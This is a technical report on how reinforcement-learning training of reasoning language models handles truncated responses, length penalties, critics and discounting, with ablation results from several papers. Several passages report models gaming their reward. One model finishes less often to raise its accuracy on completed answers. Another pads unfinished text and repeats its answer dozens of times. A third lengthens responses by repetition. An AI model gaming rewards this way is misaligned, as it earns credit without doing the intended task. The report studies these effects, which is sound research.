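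He and colleagues call this pattern a form of reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. The term fits loosely, since the model's total reward fell. The update followed accuracy among completed responses instead of the reward, and the model could raise that accuracy by finishing less often. It's unclear from the results whether the model was choosing longer and better methods or failing to finish the attempts it would have got wrong.

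Testing with a higher token limit helps to separate these possibilities. If exclusion had taught the model more thorough reasoning, that model should have scored higher once it had room to finish. He and colleagues gave the trained models up to 32,000 tokens on AIME 2024, enough that few responses were cut off, and all three rules reached the same accuracy. The model trained with a zero score used shorter responses and kept improving when the limit rose in the next training stage, so they used no mask in their final recipe. They suggest that exclusion may have suffered from a smaller effective batch as more responses were dropped from the loss. The calculation for groups of eight supports that explanation but doesn't show how much the missing data reduced accuracy.

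*EasyPPO* (2026) found a similar split in PPO, which uses a critic's estimate in place of the group mean. Masking truncated responses when training both the policy and the critic led the critic to predict the accuracy of finished responses, q, instead of the overall expected reward, pq. This corresponds to exclusion. The share of truncated responses approached 100 per cent, and overall reward stayed low even though finished responses earned more.

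The developers also tried masking truncated responses only in the policy's loss, while the critic still learned from all of them. The baseline is then pq, so the derivation for the kept rule still applies. This version was the most stable and had the highest overall score, whereas reward collapsed repeatedly in the run without any filtering. Exclusion led to more truncation in both experiments, but the better of the remaining rules differed between them. The noise from truncated responses was apparently harmful enough to make masking worthwhile in *EasyPPO* but not in the Skywork ablation.

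### Where filtering helped and where it did not

Other developers have compared training with and without filtering, and their results differ even more. The table gives the share of responses that were truncated at the start of training, where available.

| Source | Starting model | Limit (tokens) | Truncated at the start | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,000 | About 40% | No gain in accuracy with 32,000 tokens at test time |
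| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B base | 20,480 | – | AIME 2024 score up from 30 to 36 |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | About 30% | Clear gain |
| | | 16,000 | – | Smaller gain |
| | | 24,000 | – | About equal |
| | | 32,000 | – | AIME 2024 score down from 71.4 to 70.2 |
| *Tricks or Traps* | Qwen3-8B, base and aligned | 8,000 | – | Clear gain |
| | | 20,000 | – | Little gain |
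| *rStar2-Agent* | Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B base | 8,000 to 12,000 in the final recipe | Low, as responses averaged about 1,000 tokens | No gain, more overlong responses |

The six-point gain in *DAPO* is the most prominent result in favor of filtering, but it comes from a cumulative ablation, in which each row adds one technique to all the previous ones. Plain GRPO scored 30, and filtering, the first addition, raised this to 36. The score then rose to 38 with a looser cap on increases in token probability, 41 with a soft penalty on long responses, 42 with the loss averaged over tokens, and 50 with uniform groups replaced. The ablation therefore measures the effect of adding filtering to plain GRPO. It doesn't show how far the full system's score would drop without filtering, since some of the later techniques may fix the same problem.

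There is some reason to think that the drop would be small. kalomaze quotes the documentation of verl, the software that *DAPO* was built on, as saying that most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it overlapped with the length penalty. If this is right, the final score of 50 owes nothing to filtering, whatever the order of the rows suggests. (kalomaze disputes that the two overlap at all. A length penalty makes a long correct response worth less than a short one, while a mask only removes the response from the loss.)

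Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested filtering out truncated responses at four successive token limits. At 8,000 tokens, about 30 per cent of responses were too long at first, and filtering helped notably. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and was nearly gone at 24,000, and at 32,000 the model did better without filtering. The researchers conclude that truncated responses should count as failures in the later stages of training but not in the early ones.

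Each stage started from the model that had trained with filtering in the previous stage, so the last comparison, at 32,000 tokens, tests only the effect of turning filtering off near the end of training. A model trained without filtering from the beginning might have scored differently. The differences on mathematics are also small. On AIME 2024 the gap is 1.2 points, and Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of such a score at 0.7, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.0 for the difference between two independent scores. The evidence is stronger on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, where the model without filtering scored 48.0 and the one with filtering scored 45.1.

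They attribute the result to length, because a model penalized for overrunning writes more concisely and so fits more of its answers into 32,000 tokens. When the limit is raised to 64,000, the gap narrows from 1.2 points to 0.6 on AIME 2024 and from 1.2 to 0.3 on AIME 2025, as this explanation predicts. On LiveCodeBench v6, the gap is 2.9 points with 32,000 tokens and 3.0 with 64,000, so lack of space can't account for the difference there. This also goes against an earlier claim by the developers of DeepCoder, a programming model, that filtering helps a model use longer limits at test time.

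Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, also found that the benefit of filtering depends on the token limit. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, the pretrained base model and one already tuned to follow instructions. Filtering helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000, where training with filtering also produced longer responses than training without it. Unlike the other comparisons, theirs examined the content of the truncated responses. Many of those cut off at 20,000 tokens were repetitive or did not terminate, while more of those cut off at 8,000 contained normal reasoning up to the cutoff.

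Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, also suspect that repetition explains why filtering failed for them. Their model solves mathematics problems with the help of a Python interpreter. Filtering out truncated responses brought no benefit and increased the share of overlong ones. They suspect that many of these were repetitive and that, without a negative signal, nothing discouraged the model from producing them. When they went back to penalizing truncated responses, the share still occasionally jumped above 10 per cent, but it fell again within a few steps. They present this as a lesson from early development and say they don't mean to rule out filtering in general.

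The two groups disagree about what filtering does to repetition. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that in the instruction-tuned model, repetitive responses made up a growing share of overlong responses during ordinary training, and that filtering lowered this share and kept it low. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to tell a finished response from an interrupted one. But the share also falls when more non-repetitive responses run over the limit. If 50 of 100 overlong responses are repetitive and filtering adds 100 non-repetitive ones, the share drops from 50 to 25 per cent while the number of repetitive responses stays the same. The number of repetitive responses per thousand attempts would show whether filtering reduces repetition.

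### Why the results disagree

Differences in what a typical truncated response contains can explain much of the pattern. When the limit is short for the model, many truncated responses contain sound reasoning that needed more space, and a score of zero penalizes it. When the limit is generous, most sound attempts finish, and more of the truncated responses repeat themselves without making progress. A penalty is then appropriate, and masking removes it. This fits the results of Liu, Yang and colleagues at all four limits and those of Liu, Liu and colleagues at both of theirs. It may also explain *rStar2-Agent*, where responses were about 1,000 tokens long at first, so one that ran to 8,000 was more likely to have gone wrong. The initial truncation rate is a better guide to whether a penalty is appropriate than the limit itself, because 8,000 tokens was tight for the model that Liu, Yang and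 colleagues trained but generous at first for the one in *rStar2-Agent*.

*DAPO* doesn't fit so well, because filtering helped even though its limit was long and it started from a base model. Perhaps plain GRPO was so unstable that removing any source of noise helped, which would also explain why the technique later seemed redundant. This is a guess, because the ablation doesn't include filtering on top of the other fixes.

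Whether truncated samples stay in the baseline could matter just as much. According to the derivation, keeping them there still pushes the model to finish, while excluding them doesn't, and the Skywork ablation shows that the two choices can move total accuracy in opposite directions. Descriptions of filtering often leave this choice unclear. *DAPO* describes masking the loss of truncated samples, which suggests that they stay in the baseline. Shang and colleagues describe the same technique as discarding the samples entirely, which sounds more like exclusion and would make the rise in overlong responses less surprising. If the developers did implement different rules, some of the disagreement comes from using the same name for two different methods.

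Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt at an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, shows how hard it is to attribute such effects to filtering. By kalomaze's account, its developers called filtering essential for stability, then found that test results worsened as training rewards rose. They attributed the problem to batch size and reported that raising it from 32 to 128 prompts fixed it. kalomaze thinks their graphs don't show a steady improvement with batch size and suspects the filtering, but concedes that too many confounding factors are present to prove it.

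The suspicion rests on the idea that hard problems need long responses, so masking removes them from training. The length limit is partly responsible for this, with or without a mask. In the derivation, the accuracy term is p∇q under all three rules, so the model learns little about correctness from a prompt on which it rarely finishes, even when truncated responses count as failures. Excluding those responses weakens the training signal further, because fewer groups on such prompts contain both a right and a wrong finished answer. kalomaze also considers the best case for masking, in which a length penalty brings nearly all responses under the limit and the mask rarely applies. That addresses the worry about deployment only if the penalty is strong enough, and kalomaze notes that some public implementations of *DAPO* include the mask but omit the penalty.

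The hardest disagreement to explain is between He and colleagues and Liu, Yang and colleagues at 8,000 tokens. Both started from seven-billion-parameter models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, both saw 30 to 40 per cent of responses truncated at first, and both tested the trained models on AIME 2024 with 32,000 tokens. Yet one group found that filtering brought no gain in accuracy, and the other found a clear gain. Liu, Yang and colleagues used fairly easy questions in this stage, most of which DeepSeek-R1 answers in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, so a truncated response may have meant something different in their run. They also made one update per batch where He and colleagues made two, and their starting model had been trained on a different set of examples. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and neither comparison isolates them.

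## Can a truncated response be scored by what it would have become?

A developer can estimate the reward that the rest of a truncated response would have earned and use that estimate at the cutoff, instead of scoring the response zero or masking it. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the learner trains partly on its own predictions.

### Two reasons for a time limit

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argues that how to treat a cutoff depends on why the limit exists. If the limit is part of the task, as in a timed exam, nothing after it counts and the agent should know how much time is left. If the limit is only there to make training more convenient, the learner should act as though the task continued.

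The difference comes down to one line of the update. After each step, the learner moves its value estimate v for the state it has just left towards a target y. The target depends on the reward r and the next state s′:

- **Limit as part of the task:** y = r at every ending, and y = r + γ·v(s′, time left) at all other steps.
- **Limit as a convenience:** y = r at a true ending, and y = r + γ·v(s′) at all other steps, including cutoffs.

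For a language model with a terminal reward and γ = 1, an unfinished response has r = 0 at the cutoff. Treating the cutoff as the end of the episode makes the target 0, while bootstrapping makes it v(s′), the estimated chance that the response would have ended with a correct answer.

Pardo and colleagues tested both on a small grid with a 50-point goal in one corner and a 20-point goal in the opposite corner. Each move cost a point, and episodes started from random cells and lasted at most three steps. A standard agent, which had no clock and treated cutoffs as true endings, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there. An agent with a clock stayed where it was in those cases. The agent that bootstrapped at cutoffs learned to head for the 50-point goal from every cell, despite the three-step limit.

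The same choice affected a simulated one-legged robot. With a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but ended in a fall. With bootstrapping, it trained on episodes of a few hundred steps and could then hop for at least a million. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software library for reinforcement learning that builds in the distinction by reporting "termination" and "truncation" separately. The paper's example is a racing car that would crash just after the finish line. The crash doesn't matter if the race really ends there, but if the finish line is only a cutoff, the car should drive as though it had to continue.

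A token limit is part of the task if users will face the same limit, and a convenience if the developer plans to raise it later. kalomaze's argument against masking is in effect that the limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues note that when the limit never varies, an agent needs to know only the elapsed time, so a language model could learn a fixed limit from the length of its own text.

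Bootstrapping is harder for text than for a grid. In a grid, the cell where one episode stops is the starting cell of another, so the learner gets data on what follows. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a response reaches that length only at the cutoff, and the critic has no training data on what comes next. Pardo and colleagues say that their method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend varied starting states. But a response always starts from the prompt, so information about what follows token 8,000 has to come from another source.

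### Why GRPO cannot bootstrap directly

PPO can use the second target unchanged, because its critic can estimate the value of the partial response at the cutoff. *T2SPO* (2026) does this when it trains language-model agents with PPO. GRPO's group mean can't provide this estimate, because it only estimates the value of the prompt before the model has written anything.

A developer could still give every truncated response some fixed reward v. With completion probability p and completed accuracy q, the expected reward becomes pq + (1 − p)v. Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation, the average update is then

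p∇q + (q − v)∇p

The weight on finishing is the gap between what a finished response earns and what an unfinished one is assumed to be worth. The three rules from the previous section turn out to be special cases. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, they are:

| Rule | Assumed value v of a truncated response | Weight on finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masked but kept | pq = 0.3 | 0.2 |
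| Masked and excluded | q = 0.5 | 0 |

On average, then, masking is equivalent to bootstrapping with the crude guess that an unfinished response is as good as the average finished one, whether it was a line from the answer or stuck in a loop. A better estimate would be higher in the first case than in the second. It could also exceed q, if the longer attempts would more often turn out correct, and training would then push the model towards running over the limit. That is reasonable if the limit will be raised later, but otherwise harmful.

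### Estimating advantages before a response ends

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) speeds up training by adapting PPO to learn from responses still in progress. Generation takes roughly 70 to over 90 per cent of the time in a reasoning training step, according to measurements collected in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026). In a synchronous system, every processor waits for the longest response.

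Fan and colleagues allow a response up to 24,000 tokens in total but generate at most 8,000 in each training step. Finished responses make room for new prompts, while unfinished ones continue in the next step. The policy learns from all the tokens generated in the current step, including those of unfinished responses. Their advantages come from generalized advantage estimation:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

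Each δ measures how much the critic's estimate V changed when the model added a token, plus any reward received. At the end of the window, the sum includes the value of a state the model has not reached yet. Fan and colleagues assume that one token hardly changes the value, so they reuse the previous estimate. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, this makes the last δ zero. They set λ to 0.95, so a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The missing remainder therefore directly affects only the last hundred or so of the 8,000 tokens.

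Earlier tokens get their credit from changes in the critic's estimate shortly after them, so the critic's training determines whether the update reflects what happens after the window. Fan and colleagues train the critic only on finished responses and their actual rewards. Its estimates can therefore reflect successes at token 15,000, which extends the horizon past the 8,000-token window but not past the 24,000-token maximum.

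The method scored 62 per cent on AIME 2024. Fan and colleagues report that it took 60 per cent less time to match ordinary PPO with a 20,000-token limit. Its responses ended up longer than those from ordinary PPO, so the window doesn't seem to have trained the model to write shorter responses.

The critic is the main source of error, since a wrong estimate directly enters the update. Fan and colleagues suggest leaving out the newest tokens because their advantages may be noisy. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) also discards estimates near a cutoff, but on the grounds that truncated estimates have a larger bias than full ones, despite their lower variance. Bias seems the better reason, because an advantage computed a few tokens before the cut contains few terms, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on the critic.

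### Saving a response and resuming it later

Instead of estimating the score of a truncated response, a developer can let the response finish. In a partial rollout, the system saves the unfinished text, continues it in a later training step and scores it when it ends. Fan and colleagues cite Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained this way, reusing large parts of earlier responses instead of generating them again. The method doesn't need a critic, so it suits GRPO, although the group mean can't be calculated until every response in the group has ended.

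If each step allows 8,000 tokens, a response that needs 20,000 finishes in its third step and gets the reward for its actual answer. The per-step limit only postpones the reward and doesn't change the horizon. A response is still cut off if it reaches the developer's total limit.

The error arises because training has updated the model twice by the third step, so the first 8,000 tokens come from a version two updates old. Gholipour and colleagues call this policy lag. PPO-style methods partly correct for it with a ratio for each token, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it.

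Moderate lag seems tolerable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a system that updates the model in the middle of a response and has the new version continue the old one's text. It performed equally well whether training could run four or eight updates ahead of generation. It also learned faster than a system that generated whole batches with an older model, and reached a similar final level.

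### Sampling continuations from a cut point

The most direct way to find out what a response would have become is to continue it several times. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026) does this for every response, not just truncated ones. It cuts the reasoning at 90 per cent of its length, generates eight continuations and replaces the original reward with the average reward of the continuations, so a response with six correct continuations gets 0.75. The method uses no critic, and GRPO can treat the result as an ordinary reward.

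The original rewards were a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. When the model had solved a hard problem with a short response, continuations from 90 per cent of the way through that response were right as little as 74 per cent of the time on average. Many wrong responses contained reasoning that often led to the right answer when the model tried again. With the new rewards, a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model reached 95.4 per cent on AIME 2026, against 91.5 per cent with plain GRPO. The gap is about one problem out of 30, and Qian and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report by their AIME scores, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

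How far this moves the horizon depends on the length limit for continuations. For mathematics, the limit is a tenth of the original reasoning length plus about 1,000 tokens. A response with 8,000 tokens of reasoning restarts at token 7,200 and can run to about token 9,000. If a developer applied the same rule to responses cut off at 8,000 tokens, a solution reached at token 8,700 could earn credit, but one reached at token 13,000 still would not.

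Apart from that limit, the average is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the current model's chance of success from the cut point. If the true chance is one half, the standard error with eight continuations is 0.18. The cut point also affects training. When Qian and colleagues kept 25 per cent of the reasoning or less, training made the model worse, because the average mostly measured how hard the problem was. When they kept 99 per cent, the text often already contained the answer, and the AIME 2026 score was only 90.6 per cent.

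### Scoring unfinished text with a critic

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replace these samples with a prediction in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a critic by ordinary PPO on about 560,000 checked responses, froze it, and used it instead of the answer checker to train a four-billion-parameter model. The critic scores each response at its last token, whether or not the response has ended. The reward is 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Before applying the threshold, they correct the score for length, because the critic gave longer responses lower scores even when the problem and the outcome were the same.

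With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the responses were unfinished throughout training. The model still averaged 47.6 per cent on two mathematics competitions when tested with 12,288 tokens. Ordinary PPO averaged 46.6 per cent with the same training limit and 48.3 per cent with a limit of 5,120. Each result comes from a single run, so it is safest to conclude only that the critic's scores worked about as well as the checker's.

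This approach can reward a response for an answer that would have come after the cutoff, but only within the token limits used to train the critic. Li and colleagues trained the critic with limits of 8,192 and then 5,120 tokens, so it learned to predict success within those limits. When a model is trained at 4,096 tokens, its horizon therefore depends on the critic's earlier training.

The predictions are also much better at comparing problems than at comparing attempts. Li and colleagues measured how often the critic ranks a successful response above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

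| Tokens the critic has seen | Responses to any problem | Responses to the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 96% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 60% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 84% |

After 1,024 tokens, the critic's predictions reflect how hard a problem is but barely distinguish good attempts from bad ones, and the model needs that distinction to learn. When Li and colleagues trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy when tested with 12,288 tokens fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent, while the share of training responses with a correct answer rose from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent.

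They attribute the failure to the critic's poor precision on such short responses. Only 0.7 per cent of responses finished within 1,024 tokens, and 21 per cent of the responses the critic rated as successes contained a correct answer. But when they gave the critic just the first 1,024 tokens of longer responses, 88 per cent of those it rated as successes ended in a correct answer. The model can't see the limit, so its first 1,024 tokens should look much the same in both tests. The 21 per cent figure is low mostly because responses were cut off before they reached an answer, so it is weak evidence of how well the critic predicts the eventual outcome.

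The training run with a limit of 1,024 tokens used the critic's raw score, without the threshold or the length correction. The raw score also failed in a run with a limit of 8,192 tokens, where responses became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points. The tight limit probably contributed to the failure at 1,024 tokens, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the faulty reward.

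A model can also learn to write text that scores well without finishing. When Li and colleagues corrected the score for length but left out the threshold, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from about 21 to 29 per cent and then fell to 16. By the end, 97 per cent of responses hit the limit, and a typical response stated its answer 68 times. In the formula above, finishing earned little once the critic valued unfinished text about as highly as finished text.

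### Forcing an answer at the limit

Khatri and colleagues stop the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. Their software inserts a sentence to tell the model that time is up, closes the reasoning section and allows 2,000 tokens for the solution. The checker then scores that answer like any other.

This changes the task to giving the best answer by a deadline. Reasoning before the deadline earns credit if it supports a correct answer at that point, and anything the model would have worked out later has no effect on the reward. A model trained this way has an incentive to reach a provisional answer early and then improve it. The inserted sentence is also a crude version of the clock that Pardo and colleagues recommend, although it gives no warning before the deadline. Khatri and colleagues vary the sentence's position so that the model learns to cope with different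 lengths.

A forced answer can underestimate or overestimate what the response would have become. A sound derivation may be one step short and yield a wrong answer, while a lucky guess earns full reward even if the reasoning would never have led to the correct answer. Neither is an estimation error for the new task, which rewards giving the correct answer on time.

Some responses can still overrun after such an interruption. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that the smallest model it tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, often went on reasoning after giving its answer. In the main runs by Khatri and colleagues with an eight-billion-parameter model, the truncated share stayed below 5 per cent for more than nine-tenths of training, whereas shares of 10 to 15 per cent typically made their other runs unstable. When they replaced the forced answers with a penalty on long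 responses, final performance changed by no more than their margin of error.

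## How do overlong penalties compare with a real discount?

A developer can make length affect the reward before a response reaches the token limit, using either an overlong penalty or a discount factor below 1. An overlong penalty subtracts from the reward of a long response, while a discount factor multiplies the reward by a number that shrinks with every token. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the horizon as the maximum response length and adds up rewards without a discount. Under that definition, neither method changes the horizon, but both reduce the reward for a success that takes many tokens.

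### Reward as a function of length

The table compares a hard limit, *DAPO*'s overlong penalty and a discount of γ = 0.9999, which halves the reward about every 6,900 tokens. All three use a limit of 20,480 tokens and rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, as in *DAPO*. Each cell gives the reward for a correct response, then for a wrong one.

| Length of response | Hard limit | *DAPO*'s penalty | Discount, γ = 0.9999 |
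|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +0.67 / −0.67 |
| 16,384 tokens | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | +0.19 / −0.19 |
| 18,432 tokens | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −1.5 | +0.16 / −0.16 |
| 20,480 tokens, finished | +1 / −1 | 0 / −2 | +0.13 / −0.13 |
| Cut off at 20,480 tokens | −1 | −2 | −0.13 |

The discount lowers the reward most at the start of a response, while the overlong penalty lowers it only at the end. The discount removes 0.34 of a correct answer's reward over the first 4,096 tokens and only 0.07 over the last 4,096. *DAPO*'s penalty does not change the reward over the first 16,384 tokens, then lowers it by a full point over the last 4,096.

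Overlong penalties and discounts also treat wrong answers differently. *DAPO*'s penalty makes a long wrong answer score worse than a short one. But a discount shrinks the −1 for a wrong answer as well as the +1 for a right one, so a long wrong answer is penalized less. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, its expected reward before discounting is −0.4, and it can bring that closer to 0 by writing more text of any kind. A developer who wants a discount to favor brevity should therefore score wrong answers 0, because discounting doesn't change a score of 0.

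### What DAPO's ramp costs

For a response of n tokens, *DAPO* adds the following term to the correctness reward:

- 0, if n is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − n) / 4,096, if n is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if n is above 20,480

Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, so the third case never applies. A truncated response is at the bottom of the ramp and scores −2, with −1 for having no correct answer and −1 for its length. A correct response that ends on the last permitted token scores 0, which is still higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

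Inside the ramp, 1,000 more tokens reduce the reward by 1,000/4,096, or 0.244. The rewards for success and failure differ by 2, so raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds 0.02 to the expected reward. The extra tokens are therefore worthwhile only if they raise that chance by more than 12.2 points. A model that has written 16,384 tokens and has a 40 per cent chance of being right if it answers at once would gain from using the whole ramp only if that raised its chance above 90 per cent. With rewards of 1 and 0 and the same ramp, 1,000 more tokens would have to raise the chance of success by more than 24.4 points.

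The penalty also changes the incentive to finish at all. Suppose that a truncated response scores c less than any other failure, and that finished responses end before the ramp. With completion probability p and completed accuracy q, the expected reward is

J = p(2q − 1) − (1 − p)(1 + c) = p(2q + c) − (1 + c)

By this report's own calculation, a small rise in p therefore increases the expected reward by 2q + c times that rise. Without the deduction, c is 0, and there is no incentive to finish when the model has no chance of being right (q = 0), because a wrong answer and a truncated one score the same. In *DAPO*, c is 1, so finishing still earns one point more than truncation at q = 0. At q = 0.1, the deduction supplies five-sixths of the total incentive of 1.2.

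That helps against responses that repeat themselves until the length limit, but it also rewards a model for stopping early on a hard problem and guessing.

*DAPO* weakens this effect by discarding every group of responses that contains no correct answer, so a prompt on which the model always fails produces no update, however long the responses are. The incentive remains in groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. Suppose one attempt is correct, two finish early with wrong answers and one reaches the length limit. The rewards are +1, −1, −1 and −2, and GRPO turns them into advantages of about +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. Without the length penalty, all three failures would get −0.58. The penalty therefore concentrates most of the negative advantage on the truncated attempt.

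*DAPO* also discards groups in which every answer is correct. Suppose a group has four correct responses, three of them short and one of 17,000 tokens. The long one loses only 0.15, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.58 for each short response and −1.73 for the long one. They would be the same if the deduction were a hundred times smaller. A developer who copies the penalty without the filter will therefore strongly penalize length on prompts the model has already mastered.

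It is hard to say how much the penalty helps accuracy. *DAPO* reports a three-point gain from adding it, but the ablation is cumulative, so the gain measured for each change depends on the order of the additions.

### A common notation for length rewards

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, write the total reward of many such methods as

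total reward = C(y) + w(y) · S(y)

Here y is the response, C is mainly a score for correctness, S is a score for length, and w determines when the length score applies. We use w in place of the original λ because λ has another meaning later in this section. In the table, n is the length of the response and R is the ordinary correctness reward. The rows for *DAPO* and the discount are this report's own.

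| Method | C | w | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0 | 1 | R within the limit, the score of a failure beyond it |
| *DAPO* | R | 1 | 0, then a ramp down to −1 |
| Kimi k1.5, correct | R | 1 | 0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest) |
| Kimi k1.5, wrong | R | 1 | The same, but never above 0 |
| LASER | R | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 0.5 up to a target length, 0 beyond it |
| Discount, with R of 1 or 0 | R | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | γⁿ − 1 |

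The formula for Kimi k1.5, the Moonshot AI model, scores a response's length relative to the shortest and longest responses sampled for the same prompt, with no fixed length. Three correct responses of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens get length scores of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, and so would three of 200, 400 and 600 tokens. A wrong response can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short, which removes the incentive to fail quickly.

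A group-relative score adapts to difficulty because it compares each response with others to the same problem, and harder problems get longer responses. It also penalizes length however short the responses become. Even after the model has halved the length of all its responses, the longest in each group still gets −0.5. Liu, Zhou and colleagues warn that group-based rewards encourage overly short answers, particularly to simple questions. They show that, with a related method, training accuracy falls at first while the total reward rises.

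LASER gives a bonus of 0.5 to correct responses below a target length, for example 4,096 tokens, and sets the actual limit much higher, at 16,384, so that truncation is rare. Before any bonus, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −0.5. Suppose a model would be right with probability s if it answered just before the target, and s′ if it continued past it. The expected rewards are 2s − 0.5 and 1.5s′ − 0.5, so continuing raises the expected reward only if s′ is more than a third larger than s. A rise from 30 to 45 per cent is enough, but a rise from 75 to 95 per cent is not. Beyond the target, further tokens don't reduce the reward until the response nears the actual limit.

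Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested hard limits on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its average response on four mathematics benchmarks shrank from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, and accuracy fell from 56.9 to 55.3 per cent. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the four, accuracy fell from 28.9 to 24.8 per cent. Extended versions of LASER, which adjust the target length during training and set it separately for easy, medium and hard questions, gained 6.1 points on AIME with 63 per cent fewer tokens. Each result comes from a single run, and the runs differ in their settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain. LASER's advantage makes sense, though, because its bonus leaves a long correct answer with the full reward of 1, while a hard limit counts that answer as a failure.

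### The cosine reward

Some developers want longer responses only when the model is getting the answer wrong. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) designed a reward for this in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, after a plain reward of 1 for correct answers failed. Under the plain reward, the responses of two models with seven and eight billion parameters grew until they reached the 16,000-token context limit. Training accuracy then fell, at some points to nearly zero.

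Their cosine reward gives short correct answers more than long correct ones, and short wrong answers less than long wrong ones. For a response of n tokens and a limit of L, let

u = ½(1 + cos(πn/L))

The factor u falls smoothly from 1 at length zero to 0 at the limit. The reward is r_L + (r_0 − r_L)·u, where r_0 and r_L are the chosen rewards at length zero and at the limit. Correct and wrong answers each have their own pair of values. The formula in the paper's appendix swaps the two endpoints, so this version follows the definitions in the main text. In one set of experiments, as length increased, the reward for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1 and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A response that hit the limit got −10.

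These numbers have a consequence that is easy to overlook. If the model has a chance s of being right, its expected reward is

s(1 + u) − 10u(1 − s) = s + u(11s − 10)

Writing more lowers u, which raises the expected reward whenever s is below 10/11 (about 91 per cent), even if the extra text does not improve the answer. At s = 50 per cent, the expected reward is −1.75 for a response that stops halfway to the limit and almost +0.5 for one that stops just short of it. Only the −10 penalty for truncation keeps the model from writing past the limit.

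Yeo and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation. The cosine reward stabilized length and accuracy, but with enough training the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. They added a penalty for repeated phrases, which shortened responses and improved test results. They describe the ratio between the rewards for right and wrong answers as a kind of trained risk aversion, since it determines how confident the model has to be before stopping to answer is worthwhile.

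A discount on a 1-or-0 reward doesn't behave like this, because it leaves failures at 0. A discount on rewards of +1 and −1 pushes in the same direction, but its threshold is 50 per cent.

### Discounting the reward by length

In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe a γ below 1 as a possible lightweight way to control length. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, provide one of the few direct tests. Their reward is

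γᴷ · (correctness reward) + (formatting reward)

where K counts only the tokens between the tags that enclose the reasoning. The final answer and the formatting are free. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or shortened the answer itself, for instance by leaving zeros off a long number.

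They justify the method with a theorem about policies that are Blackwell optimal, meaning that they are optimal for every γ from some value up to 1. Let s be the probability of success, m the average length of a successful response and ε = 1 − γ. The expected discounted reward is then

s · (1 − ε(m − 1)) + an error of order ε²

As ε shrinks, the first factor dominates. A Blackwell optimal policy must therefore have the highest possible probability of success and, among policies with that probability, the shortest successful responses. The theorem assumes a maximum response length and a reward of 1 or 0 that depends only on the finished response. To guarantee that a Blackwell optimal policy exists, Ayoub and colleagues also assume a finite set of policies, which is reasonable if the deployed model always picks the most likely next token.

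They conclude from this that accuracy and length don't conflict until responses shrink below some threshold that depends on the problem and the model. That is correct but weaker than it sounds, because length matters only in choosing between equally accurate policies. If another 2,000 tokens add even a little accuracy, a Blackwell optimal policy writes them. Suppose one method is right 80 per cent of the time with 1,000 tokens and another is right 82 per cent of the time with 3,000. The longer method has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.999988, so training with γ = 0.9999 would favour the shorter method and give up two points of accuracy.

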